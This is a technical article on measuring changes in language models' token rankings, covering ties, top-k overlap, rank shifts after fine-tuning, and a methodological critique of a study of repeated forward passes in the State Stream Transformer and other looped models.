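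Ties can also make two rankings look more alike than they are. Software that lists tied tokens in vocabulary order will put them in the same order in both runs. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that breaking ties by document number inflated the overlap scores of search results. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise. One of their alternatives uses a simple formula to average over every possible order of the tied items. If three tokens tie for ranks 4 to 6, each counts as two thirds of a member of the top five. Averaging suits rounded logits, because rounding hides an order that more precise arithmetic might show.

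Storage is another problem, because the 16-bit logits for a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens take up about half a megabyte per position. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory limits often prevent researchers from retrieving the full distribution. If the experimenter saves only the top 100 tokens, a new top token from further down has no recorded entry rank. Dropping such cases would make the perturbation look milder than it was. It is better to record them as "above 100" and report the median, which a few unknown large values barely affect. An even better option is to count how many tokens outranked the new top token before the perturbation, while both sets of logits are in memory, and save only that number.

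A token's rank is also a poor guide to the quality of the answer that follows. *First-Token Exploration* forced models to begin their answers with lower-ranked tokens and then let them continue. Between the first- and 20th-ranked tokens, accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points in the nine combinations. In a base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction tuning, however, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. So starting with a low-ranked token can work nearly as well as starting with the top one, at least after tuning. This evidence covers only the first token, and a low-ranked digit in the middle of a calculation could do far more harm.

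Rank statistics treat "so" and "therefore" as different tokens, and "The" and "the" as well. One could merge such variants before counting, but a choice between near-synonyms can still affect the text that follows. Meng and colleagues took a model trained by reinforcement learning and replaced about 5% of its tokens with choices from the model it started from. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, although most of the substitutes looked plausible and many were interchangeable to a human reader. The substitutes weren't all synonyms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of synonyms, but it is a reason to report both the raw count and a merged one.

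### Choosing k and a baseline

With k = 1, average overlap equals 1 minus the flip rate. For greedy decoding, a k of 3 or 5 covers the tokens most likely to become the top token. If the model samples, the natural choice is the set of tokens the sampling rule allows. Another option is to add tokens in order of probability until they reach a fixed share of the total. In the five-token example, the top three have about 96.5% of the probability. But at a position where one token has 99%, a top-100 list is almost entirely tokens with negligible probability.

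Measuring overlap at several values of k is more informative than measuring it at one. When A and B swap places, overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. When D rises to the top, overlap is 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 1 at k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A sharp increase between k = 1 and k = 2 is therefore typical of swaps between the top two tokens.

The term "top-k overlap" can also refer to hidden states. Aviss compares the 1,024 largest of the 5,376 numbers in a hidden state, ignoring their signs, and chose that k because it gave the widest range between stable and reorganised positions. Two random sets of that size would share 19% of their members on average, so an overlap of 0.3 is close to chance. For the top 100 of 262,000 tokens, chance overlap is practically zero. Choosing k this way can exaggerate the contrast between positions, although Aviss found that other values preserved the separation. Choosing k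 on separate prompts avoids the problem.

The experimenter can get a baseline by calculating the same statistics, with the same k and at the same positions, on the control runs that set the noise floor. If a change of batch size typically replaces two of the top 100 tokens, a perturbation that replaces three has had little effect beyond noise. Entry ranks need a much longer baseline because they can be measured only at flips, and harmless changes cause so few flips. The experimenter should also compare flipped positions with flipped positions in the baseline, since flips occur mostly where several tokens already had similar probabilities.

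### Ranks before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have used entry ranks most widely to study training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions tuned to act as assistants. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, fed the same text to the base model, and looked up the base model's rank for each token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first in the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Shifted tokens were often related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

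*Nudging* (2024) used a similar comparison to find where such disagreements occur. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions that tuning affected. Like flips from rounding, the changes were concentrated where the base model had low confidence.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the scheme to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, is the share of changed top tokens that had ranked second or third.

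| Training | Rank 1 before | Rank 2 or 3 | Rank 4 or lower | Changes from rank 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tuning (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 65% |
| Supervised (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | 74% |
| GRPO (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 96% |

GRPO changed fewer top tokens, and nearly all the new ones had already ranked near the top in the base model. For tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower, *The Imitation Game* also divides the base rank by the rank after training, so a token that moves from 12th to third scores 4. A token that moves from 400th to 100th gets the same score, though the move would hardly affect the output.

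These percentages measure changes in the top token only if the text comes from greedy decoding. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses the same three categories to estimate how often a trained model samples tokens that its base model ranks below third. But the base model also samples its own low-ranked tokens sometimes. In the five-token example, the unperturbed model would sample something other than A about 43% of the time, and D or E about 3.5% of the time. The baseline is therefore how often such tokens appear in the base model's own samples.

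Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. The average rank shift was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after one form of supervised fine-tuning. These averages need careful interpretation, because 10.6 could come from moderate shifts everywhere or from a shift of 1,060 in one token out of a hundred. On one riddle, 15 tokens had shifted in the reinforcement-trained model's answer and 390 in a supervised model's. Each model wrote its own answer, so the counts also depend on the content and length of the answers. Still, KL divergence on MATH-500 was also lower after reinforcement learning, at 0.084 compared with 0.372 after supervised fine-tuning.

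Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and the less constrained DAPO, looking only at positions where training had substantially changed the probabilities. The top token stayed the same at about 30% of these positions. Across all the positions studied, the new model's top token had been in the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. Where the top token did change, the new one had ranked second or third roughly 86% of the time for SimpleRL and 71% for DAPO. These shares probably understate how common close swaps are, because a swap between nearly tied tokens may change the probabilities too little to be included. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at the positions studied had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare cases may still matter for reasoning,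 but they did not test them separately.

Training can also change a model considerably while leaving most of its top tokens the same. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on the same solutions. On an arithmetic task, their top token differed from the starting model's at only about 8% of positions, and 68% to 71% of the measured drift came from positions where the top token was the same. In two larger models, much of the drift was excessive sharpening, in which the model becomes too confident in its existing choices. If sharpening preserves the order of the tokens, overlap, tau and RBO don't change, so detecting it requires comparing the probabilities.

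## Winners from deep in the ranking: a case study of repeated forward passes

Extra forward passes can reorder the token ranking even though the weights stay fixed. Aviss recorded this in the State Stream Transformer V2 (SST), which can make up to four passes per token. Some tokens that finished first had earlier ranked far below second, and Aviss interprets such flips as signs of structured reasoning inside the network. The figures rule out rounding as the cause of the largest flips, but they support the claim about reasoning much less strongly, partly because most of those flips occurred at the first token of an answer.

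### A model that carries its state forward

In an ordinary transformer, one position influences the next only through attention and the emitted text. The SST adds another route. At each layer it stores the result of the feedforward step and mixes a little of it into the same layer at the next position:

x(t) = (1 − α) h(t) + α c(t−1)

c(t) = x(t) + feedforward output for x(t).

Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t after the attention step, and c(t−1) is the stored state from the previous position, rescaled to a standard size. The mixing weight α has a separate value for each of the 5,376 entries in the hidden state at each layer. After training, all the values lay between 0.024 and 0.035. If an entry of the hidden state is 10 and the stored entry is 2, an α of 0.027 gives 9.78. The change is small, but it happens at all 62 layers, and each layer works on the altered output of the one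 below.

On an extra pass, the model runs the same position through the layers again and mixes in the state that the previous pass stored. Only the last pass determines the emitted token. A run with four passes produces four rankings at every position, and Aviss saved all of them.

Aviss built the SST from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by training small add-on matrices and the mixing weights on 6,579 school mathematics problems with solutions in Python. Exact training would be slow because each position needs the finished state of the one before it, so Aviss processed every text twice instead. The first round, without mixing, gave an approximate state for each position, and the second mixed each position's state into the next. These two rounds imitate normal use, in which the model makes one pass per token. On four validation examples, the two-round method gave the same top token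 as the exact calculation at all 92 positions with a carried state.

*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes an earlier version that added a stored state to Llama models without training them. It needed several passes per token to write coherent text, whereas V2 can do so with one.

### Comparing runs and comparing passes

The token-level analysis uses the 198 GPQA-Diamond science questions. The model answered each question four times by greedy decoding, once each with one, two, three and four passes per token. Aviss analysed the first ten tokens of each answer.

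A cross-run comparison is between the final rankings of two separate runs, such as the one-pass and three-pass runs. It stops at the first divergence, so both runs have the same preceding text. The runs can still differ in two ways at once, because the one with more passes at the current position has also inherited states that earlier extra passes altered.

Comparing two passes at the same position within one run separates these effects. Both passes follow the same text and the same states from earlier positions, so any difference comes from the extra passes at that position, and the comparison can use all ten tokens. Aviss compared the first pass with the second in three runs, with the third in two runs and with the fourth in one. These six comparisons, made at ten positions in each of 198 questions, give 11,880 pairs of passes.

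Many of these comparisons repeat one another. At the first generated token there is no carried state, so all the runs perform the same calculation. If the top token there changes on the second pass and stays changed, that single event counts as six flips. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they count such repeats as separate observations.

### Where the 0.976 threshold comes from

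Aviss grouped positions by how much the extra passes changed the hidden state, measured by the share of the 1,024 largest entries that the first and fourth passes have in common. With 198 questions, ten positions and 62 layers, this gives 122,760 values.

Aviss then fitted two bell curves to them. One was narrow, with a mean of 0.990 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and covered 86.2% of the values. The other was broad, with a mean of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.092. A value of 0.976 is equally likely to belong to either curve. Aviss calls positions above this threshold "stable" and those below it "low-overlap" or "basin shifts".

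An overlap of 0.976 means about 25 of the 1,024 entries changed. At the first generated token, the average overlap between the first two passes was 0.635, or about 374 changed entries. The low-overlap label therefore covers both mild and drastic changes. Fitting three to five curves moved the threshold by less than 0.003, so its location is robust. But the additional curves split the low-overlap group into smaller ones, which suggests that it contains changes of many sizes rather than a single distinct state.

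The paper is less clear about how it combines 62 values, one per layer, into a single label for each position. One analysis used layers 20 to 35 and found 353 low-overlap positions among 1,980. Elsewhere, Aviss reports between one and seven per question with a median of three, which would require at least 396 in total, so the two counts must be based on different rules.

### What happened at the flips

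Within runs, the two groups of flips look very different.

| Within-run measure | Low-overlap positions | Stable positions |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 439 of 2,101 (20.9%) | 81 of 9,779 (0.8%) |
| Top-100 tokens replaced, median (range) | 54 (1–76) | 1 (0–3) |
| Entry rank | Median 4, maximum 50 | Always 2 |
| Mean margin before the flip | 1.61 nats | 0.057 nats |
| Largest margin before a flip | 6.375 nats | 0.125 nats |
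| Exact ties before the flip | 5.0% | 54.3% |
| Median log-probability lost by the old top token | 1.11 nats | 0.0625 nats |

The stable flips look like ordinary near-ties. In 44 of the 81, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores, so the new winner's entry rank would be 1 if tied tokens shared a rank. The other 37 had the smallest gap the number format could represent. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, and Khan and R found that rounding alone reversed margins of up to 0.375. The stable flip rate of 0.8% is close to the nearly 1% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got from batching in BF16 in a much smaller model.

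Rounding cannot explain most of the low-overlap flips. At the mean margin of 1.61 nats, the old top token was about five times as probable as the runner-up, and at the maximum of 6.375 nats, it was nearly 590 times as probable. These figures understate the change because they measure the lead over the runner-up, and at least half of the new winners had ranked fourth or lower. Those tokens started at least as far behind the top token as the runner-up did, and usually further.

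In a typical low-overlap flip, a token from further down the ranking overtakes the leaders and most of them remain close behind it, much like the rise of D in the five-token example. The old top token lost 1.21 nats of log-probability on average, which is less than the average margin, so the new top token must also have gained at least 0.40 nats on average. The former top five tokens that stayed within the top 100 moved by a median of only one place.

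Aviss also tested the rounding explanation directly. At low-overlap positions, 91.3% of the changes in individual hidden-state entries between the first two passes exceeded the maximum rounding error for an entry of that size. The median change was 2.9 times that error at the lowest layer and 28.9 times at the highest.

In about four out of five low-overlap comparisons, the lower ranks changed but the top token stayed the same. Across all low-overlap comparisons, the median number of replaced tokens was 46, and in a quarter of them, three or fewer were replaced.

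Aviss argues that the two groups reflect different processes rather than one process at different strengths. The contrast in the table is weak evidence for this. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, so positions with large internal changes should also show large changes in the ranking. A single process of varying strength would therefore produce the same contrast when positions are grouped by the size of the internal change.

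### The first token accounts for most of it

Across all six pairs of runs combined, the top token changed at 12.0% of low-overlap positions and 3.5% of stable ones. The paper also reports results for the three pairs that include the one-pass run, and subtracting these from the total gives the results for the three pairs of deeper runs.

| Runs compared | Flips at low-overlap positions | Flips at stable positions |
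|---|---|---|
| One pass with two, three or four | 237 of 1,046 (22.7%) | 180 of 1,885 (9.5%) |
| Two, three and four with each other | 14 of 1,044 (1.3%) | 44 of 4,604 (1.0%) |
| All six pairs | 251 of 2,090 (12.0%) | 224 of 6,489 (3.5%) |

Among runs with at least two passes, low-overlap positions flipped hardly more often than stable ones. Aviss gives a pooled odds ratio of 3.8, but the ratio is 2.8 for pairs that include the one-pass run and 1.4 for the others. The pooled ratio is higher than both because comparisons with the one-pass run have more flips and a larger share of low-overlap positions.

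The one-pass run probably stands out because of its first generated token. On the first pass at that token, the model has no stored state to mix in and works like an ordinary transformer, but the second pass does mix one in. At every later position, even the first pass includes a carried state. Comparing passes at the first token therefore amounts to comparing the model without and with its new mechanism, which may be why all 198 questions showed low overlap there.

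The published counts also limit how many flips could have occurred elsewhere. The number of passes changed the first token in 75 questions. Each question contributes up to three flips in comparisons with the one-pass run, so together they contribute at most 225. A question contributes fewer than three only if its two-, three- and four-pass runs disagree with one another at the first token, which produces at least two flips among those runs. There were only 58 such flips, so at most 29 questions contribute fewer than three, and each of those still contributes at least one. The first token therefore accounts for between 167 and 225 of the 237 low-overlap flips.

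| Position, compared with the one-pass run | Comparisons | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (always low-overlap) | 594 | 167–225 | 28–38% |
| Low-overlap, next nine tokens | 452 | 12–70 | 3–15% |
| Stable, next nine tokens | 1,885 | 180 | 9.5% |

We can't tell from the paper's totals whether, after the first token, low-overlap positions flipped more often than stable ones, less often or equally often. That would require a breakdown by position.

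By the same reasoning, at least 305 of the 439 low-overlap within-run flips also occurred at the first token, and these came from at most 75 questions. For these flips, though, some association remains at later tokens. In the four-pass run, the top token changed between the first and second pass at 88 positions, 81 of them low-overlap. At most 75 of the 81 were first tokens, so at least six were later ones, compared with seven flips at the far more numerous stable positions.

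### Why the causal order could not have come out otherwise

Aviss concludes that changes in the hidden state cause the changes in output, because low overlap did not appear after the first flip in any of the 198 questions. Low overlap and the first flip coincided at the first token in 75 questions. The first flip came within the next nine tokens in 66 questions and later in the other 57.

This result was inevitable because every question had low overlap at the first token, and no flip can occur before that token. The table would have looked the same if all the later flips had been random. Any change in the logits must come from a change in the final hidden state, but that is also true of changes caused by rounding errors and injected noise.

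In the cross-run comparisons, a median of 20 of the top 100 tokens differed at stable positions, although extra passes at the position itself replaced only one. Aviss attributes the difference to earlier low-overlap positions, whose altered states the model carried forward. The effect must come from earlier positions, since the text was identical. But every question began with a low-overlap position, so there were no questions without one for comparison. The many small changes at earlier stable positions might also have contributed.

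To test the causal claim, an experimenter could run the model with extra passes, replace the stored state at a low-overlap position with the state from its first pass, and see whether the later flips disappear. The same replacement at a stable position would serve as a control.

### Extra passes as an unfamiliar disturbance

During training, the state passed to the SST always came from the previous position. An extra pass instead gives it a state from the same position. Aviss deliberately left extra passes out of training because the model might otherwise have learned to defer computation to later passes. A large change on the second pass could therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Accuracy fell when every token received extra passes, which is consistent with this explanation.

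Other models that repeat their layers give mixed evidence. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simply repeating blocks of a trained model made its results systematically worse, as one would expect if repetition pushed the hidden states outside their usual range. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) studied Ouro, a family of models trained to run their layers up to four times. Performance generally peaked at or near four passes and declined at six to eight.

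*UpLoop* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which a model trained with up to three passes improved when given a fourth. Its average benchmark score rose from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. But the model had already learned to use repeated passes, so a fourth pass was a smaller change for it than a second pass was for the SST. The damped repetition that Chen and colleagues tested also produced small gains in models not trained to use repeated passes. Passes that a model wasn't trained on are therefore not always harmful, but their effects need to be checked case by case.

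### When a helpful direction goes too far

An update that starts towards the right answer can still make that answer less likely. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, examined this in two families of looped models. They moved gradually from the hidden states before a pass to those after it, measuring the log-probability of a reference answer along the way. In a finite-step failure, the log-probability rises at first but ends below its starting value.

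If the logits change in a straight line, an exact formula describes the result for a single reference token:

change in log-probability = initial slope − KL divergence.

The initial slope is the gain the reference token would get if the full step continued at the rate of its first tiny part. The KL divergence measures how much the predictions change over the full step. A large reshuffling therefore reduces the gain, and the reference token benefits only if the initial slope is larger than the KL divergence.

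In the five-token example, suppose the correct answer is C, whose logit does not change. A quarter of the shift lowers A's logit by 0.125 and raises D's by 0.7. C's probability increases from 8.5% to 8.8%, because A's probability falls by more than D's rises. With the full shift, D's probability rises much more, and C's falls to 7.0%. The change in C's log-probability is its initial slope minus the KL divergence, 0.205 − 0.398 = −0.193 nats.

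Guo and colleagues found such failures in all nine combinations of model and task they tested, including those where extra passes helped on average. In four settings, taking only a quarter of the step raised support for the answer above its starting level in 72.2% to 83.2% of the failures they selected. They measured this immediately after the shortened step, without feeding the result into further passes, so it doesn't show that shorter steps would improve a whole answer.

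Some of the SST's large flips could be overshoots of this kind. A median of 54 replaced tokens indicates a big step, but neither that nor the new winner's entry rank shows whether a smaller step would have produced a better answer.

### Changed wording or changed reasoning?

Aviss does not report which tokens changed places at any flip. This matters especially for the first ten tokens, when an answer to a science question may still be in its opening phrase. A flip from "The" to "To" may change only the wording, but it can also lead to a different line of argument, since every later token depends on it.

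The training format is another possible explanation. In the example that Aviss prints, each of the model's turns opens with a marker that starts a block of Python code. On a science question, the first token might therefore determine whether the model writes code or an explanation. A model trained on a few thousand such examples could strongly favour either one, so a switch from one to the other could overturn a large margin and reorder much of the list. This is a conjecture, but a table of the old and new tokens at the 75 changed openings would be enough to check it.

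Scoring the flips against known text would be more informative. Fu, You and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think-at-Hard* for a 1.7-billion-parameter Ouro model trained to make two passes. They gave it worked solutions and checked after each pass whether its top token matched the actual next token.

| First pass | Second pass | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 71.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.7% |
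| Right | Wrong | 2.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.2% |

The second pass corrected about four times as many predictions as it spoiled, which cannot be determined from a count of flips alone. The test is imperfect because a token can differ from the reference text and still be sensible. Fu and colleagues also trained a model that makes a second pass only at difficult tokens, and report that it did so most often at "But" and "So". Such words can set the direction of an argument, so even flips between common words may matter, and judging whether they do requires knowing which words changed.

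### What a random perturbation of equal size would add

Aviss compared low-overlap positions with stable ones but had no random control. The flips at low-overlap positions are larger than those at stable positions, but the SST might react the same way to any disturbance of that size. In Felicio's damaged models, tokens ranked below second also became the top choice.

A control for the SST would be fairly simple, because an extra pass differs from the first mainly in the state it mixes in. An experimenter could replace that state at each layer with a random vector of the same length, run the pass as usual, and repeat with several draws. The flip rates, margins, entry ranks and replaced tokens would then be directly comparable with the original run. The first token's results belong in a separate row because so many of the flips occur there.

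*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* used such a control in its test of failed items. Shifting towards a clean counterpart raised the correct answer's margin by 2.15 on average, compared with 0.01 for random shifts of the same length, and did better than the average random shift in 70 of 72 cases. A similar difference in the SST would rule out the size of the disturbance as the explanation for its winners from deep in the ranking.

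A random vector of equal length may still be too weak a control, so the experimenter could instead match the vector by its effect on the output, as Ferrara proposes. Ferrara measures that effect by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of two distributions from their average. The experimenter would then compare which tokens win and their entry ranks, not how many tokens change.

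A stored state from a different question would be a stricter control than random numbers, because it has a realistic size and structure but contains nothing about the question at hand. If it also moved tokens to the top from equally deep in the ranking, the flips would reflect a general reaction to receiving an extra state. If only the question's own state did this, the content of that state would matter, and the experimenter could then check whether the new tokens lead to better answers.

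## Changes that reverse at later steps

A change in the top token is better evidence of revision if it persists through further computation. Checking this takes at least three readings of the same position, one before the change, one after it and one later still. Aviss saved up to four readings for each token of the State Stream Transformer (SST), one per pass. Other researchers have taken similar series across a model's layers, the repeated passes of looped models, and the sentences of written reasoning.

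### Following a top token from step to step

Suppose we read the top token at five successive steps, and B overtakes A at some point.

| Top token at steps 1 to 5 | Flips | What became of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, A, A | 2 | Return: the old winner is back after one step |
| A, B, D, D, D | 2 | Move to a third token |
| A, B, B, B, B | 1 | Persistence: B stays on top to the end |
| A, A, A, A, B | 1 | Unknown, because no later step follows |

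The persistence of a flip is the number of later steps for which the new token stays on top. A flip at the last step has no chance to reverse, so a fair comparison follows every flip for the same number of later steps. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure, the decision iteration, as the first pass from which the top token never changes again. The decision iteration also depends on where the series stops, since one more pass might change the top token.

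If fresh random noise disturbs a fixed set of logits at every step, the original top token soon returns to first place. A token that ranks first in 90% of readings returns at the next step after 90% of its losses, and a token tied with a single rival returns after half of them. A change that lasts many steps is therefore evidence against fresh noise as the cause. It doesn't show that the change was an improvement, because a damaged weight used in every pass can also produce a lasting flip.

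Flips are hardest to interpret when the steps are layers. The logit lens applies the output layer to intermediate hidden states, but the output layer was trained only on the final one. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the lens mostly ranked uncommon tokens first, probably because it could not decode those states. A flip between two early layers may therefore come from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens reduces this problem by using a small trained translation for each layer.

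Even with a tuned lens, a token can rank first at one layer and lose that rank at a later one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and recorded the earliest layer at which the correct next token ranked first. The correct token ranked first at some layer in 47% of cases, but the final output was correct in only 39%. In about 8% of cases, therefore, the correct token ranked first at an intermediate layer and was later overtaken. The paper calls the first arrival a "lock-in", but its count includes tokens that later lose first place.

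*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses a narrower list, ranking only the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question at each layer. This stops unrelated tokens from adding flips, but it also hides any move to a token outside the list.

### Two baselines for a reversal

A logit can reverse, rising at one step and falling at the next, without an argmax flip. Some reversals happen by chance, and the number of chance reversals depends on the process.

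Suppose first that a logit has a fixed value and each step's reading adds independent noise to it. The direction of change reverses when the middle of three successive readings is the highest or lowest. All six orders of the readings are equally likely, and the middle reading is the highest or lowest in four of them, so the reversal rate is two thirds. This holds for any noise distribution that never produces exact ties.

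In a symmetric random walk, by contrast, each step adds to the last value a change that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The first and second changes have opposite signs half of the time, so the reversal rate is one half.

Another useful measure is how often the second change undoes more than half of the first. Under independent noise this happens half of the time, because the third reading is equally likely to be closer to the first reading or the second.

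| Process | Reversals of direction | Second change undoes more than half of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise around a fixed value | 67% | 50% |
| Random walk with normally distributed steps | 50% | 35% |
| Steady movement in one direction | 0% | 0% |
| Cycle between two values | 100% | 100% |

Rounding changes these figures. If it leaves a logit with only two possible values, any two moves in a row must be in opposite directions, even if pure noise causes them.

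### Reversals across the SST's runs

Aviss measured reversals at 950 positions where the runs with one, two, three and four passes still shared the same text. These positions gave 46,904 token scores (log-probabilities), or about 49 per position. Of these scores, 61.4% moved in one direction from two to three passes and in the opposite direction from three to four. This rate lies between the two baselines, somewhat closer to the one for independent noise.

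The comparison is rough, partly because scores at one position are not independent. A large gain for one token lowers the log-probabilities of all the others. About 17% of scores also appear not to have changed between three and four passes, since 61.4% reversed and about 22% continued in the same direction. The share that continued was 27.3% at low-overlap positions (where extra passes sharply changed the hidden state) and 19.2% at stable positions. Among the scores that did change, about 74% reversed, which is above both baselines, though rounding would push this rate up.

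Aviss also reports a cumulative ratio of 0.95, which is the shift from two to four passes divided by the shift from two to three. A ratio of 1 means the four-pass run kept the whole shift, and 0 means it returned to the two-pass result. The reported ratio suggests that the shifts mostly lasted and rules out a cycle in which each extra pass undoes the one before.

Reversals can be frequent while the ratio stays near 1 if most of them are small. Suppose ten scores each rise by 1.0, then six fall by 0.3 and the other four rise by a further 0.325. Six of the ten scores have reversed direction, but the average net shift across all ten is still 95% of the first shift.

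The meaning of 0.95 depends on how Aviss combined thousands of scores into one ratio, which is unclear. The ratio was 1.081 at low-overlap positions and 0.878 at stable ones. Averaging these, weighted by the number of scores, gives 0.95, so the figure is probably a mean of individual ratios, though it may or may not ignore signs. If it were instead the average size of the shift over the longer interval divided by the average size over the shorter one, independent noise would give exactly 1, because any two noisy readings are equally far apart on average. A random walk with normally distributed steps would give 1.41. In that case, 0.95 would be no evidence that the shifts lasted.

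At stable positions, 31.9% of the scores later reversed more than half of their first shift. If that group includes scores that went past their starting point, as its label implies, independent noise would have put 50% of scores in it. In that case, the shifts lasted longer than independent noise would allow, even though small reversals were common.

### Later flips in the four-pass run

Top tokens changed much less often after the second pass. In the four-pass run of 1,980 positions, Aviss counted 88 flips between the first and second pass (4.4% of positions), 19 between the second and third (1.0%), and 18 between the third and fourth (0.9%).

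Of the 81 low-overlap positions that flipped on the second pass, four (4.9%) changed again on the third and five (6.2%) changed on the fourth. The third-pass rate is about five times the average for that transition. A higher rate is unsurprising, because a position that has just flipped is likely to have several strong candidates. Comparing these positions with unflipped ones of similar margin would show whether the earlier flip itself matters. The 4.9% rate is uncertain because it is based on only four cases, and Aviss gives a range of 1.4% to 12.2%.

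At least 72 of the 81 positions kept their new top token through the fourth pass. Fresh noise around the original ranking would have brought back many of the original top tokens, so these flips were not momentary. However, most of them occurred at the first generated token, where the first pass has no stored state but the later passes do. That difference alone could make the later passes agree with one another, even if the stored state held nothing useful.

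Aviss does not report whether the positions that changed again went back to the old winner or on to a third token. The rate of later changes also depends on whether it is counted by question or by position. Across separate runs, the top token changed between one and two passes in 139 questions, and 26 of them (18.7%) had further changes later. This rate is higher than the rate for a single position because each question has several positions where the top token can change.

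The hidden state was less settled than the top token. At 186 positions it changed sharply at all three transitions, which amounts to 372 sharp changes after the first transition. The top token flipped only 37 times after the first transition in the whole run. In a separate test with eight passes, the distance the hidden state moved fell close to zero by the second pass at most of the 1,536 positions, but rose and fell again at some. Aviss concludes from these exceptions that the model does not converge. They show that it doesn't converge at every position, but most positions in that test look settled.

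### Rank trajectories inside Huginn

Huginn is a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same block of four layers many times for each token. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Huginn works through a calculation in stages. They told it to give only the final answer to short arithmetic problems, ran 16 loops, and tracked the ranks of particular tokens.

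Lu and colleagues first found that, on 100 problems, the rank of the eventual answer rose and fell in a regular pattern within every loop. At the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but it gave digits when they first passed the same hidden state through the model's two closing layers. The swings therefore came from how they decoded each layer rather than from repeated changes of answer. To avoid them, they compared the same layer across loops.

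They then chose 67 problems that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For example, in 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model calculated in stages, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7.

The digits for the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank during the first few loops, with the final result generally ranked higher. Around step 6, the two swapped order in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be reassessing its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they leave this open. They see little evidence of step-by-step reasoning because there was no clear period when the intermediate result ranked first, and because extra loops improved accuracy far less than written steps did. They add that their tools might miss reasoning that is more spread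 out across the hidden state.

The swap near step 6 is hard to interpret without a better control. The comparison token was "the", which any digit should outrank when every answer is a number. Comparing "6" with a digit unrelated to the problem would show whether it rises because it is the intermediate result or because it is a digit. Huginn also begins its loops from random numbers, so running each problem several times would show how much of the early movement depends on the starting point.

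### Whether looped models settle

A fixed point is a hidden state that a further pass leaves unchanged. Once a model reaches one, its logits stop changing, so no more flips can occur. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats fixed points as a sign that the reasoning is complete, but a model can also reach a fixed point when its answer is wrong.

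Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each hidden state was from its value after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama given loops after its original training converged quickly. Ouro 1.4B, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, kept drifting. In the models that converge, each layer of the block converges to its own state, and the hidden state repeats the same cycle in every loop. Readings from different layers can therefore still differ after the model has converged.

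Blayney and colleagues trace much of the difference to whether the model reads the prompt again in every loop. In simplified form, each loop multiplies the current state by a number ρ and adds the prompt. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.06 after four loops if ρ is 0.5, and stays at 1 if ρ is 1. They trained small versions of Parcae with different values of ρ and up to 16 loops. The model with ρ at 0.25 remained stable far beyond 16 loops, but with ρ at 1, the hidden state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

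In a model with a small ρ, injected noise fades because of the model's design, so a flip that disappears is weak evidence of how firmly the model held its original answer. When ρ is close to 1, even a meaningless disturbance can last. Olszowiec and colleagues saw this contrast when they added noise to the starting state of eight looped models. Models that reread the prompt kept answering normally with noise 50 times as large as the state, though the wording of their answers changed. Ouro and LoopUS, which receive the prompt only once, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state.

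A settled hidden state differs from a settled top token. Olszowiec and colleagues count a hidden state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as large as its first.

| Model | Loops | Tokens whose state settled | Answer tokens whose top token was final after one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 16 | 98–100% | 33% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 76–89% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 76–89% |
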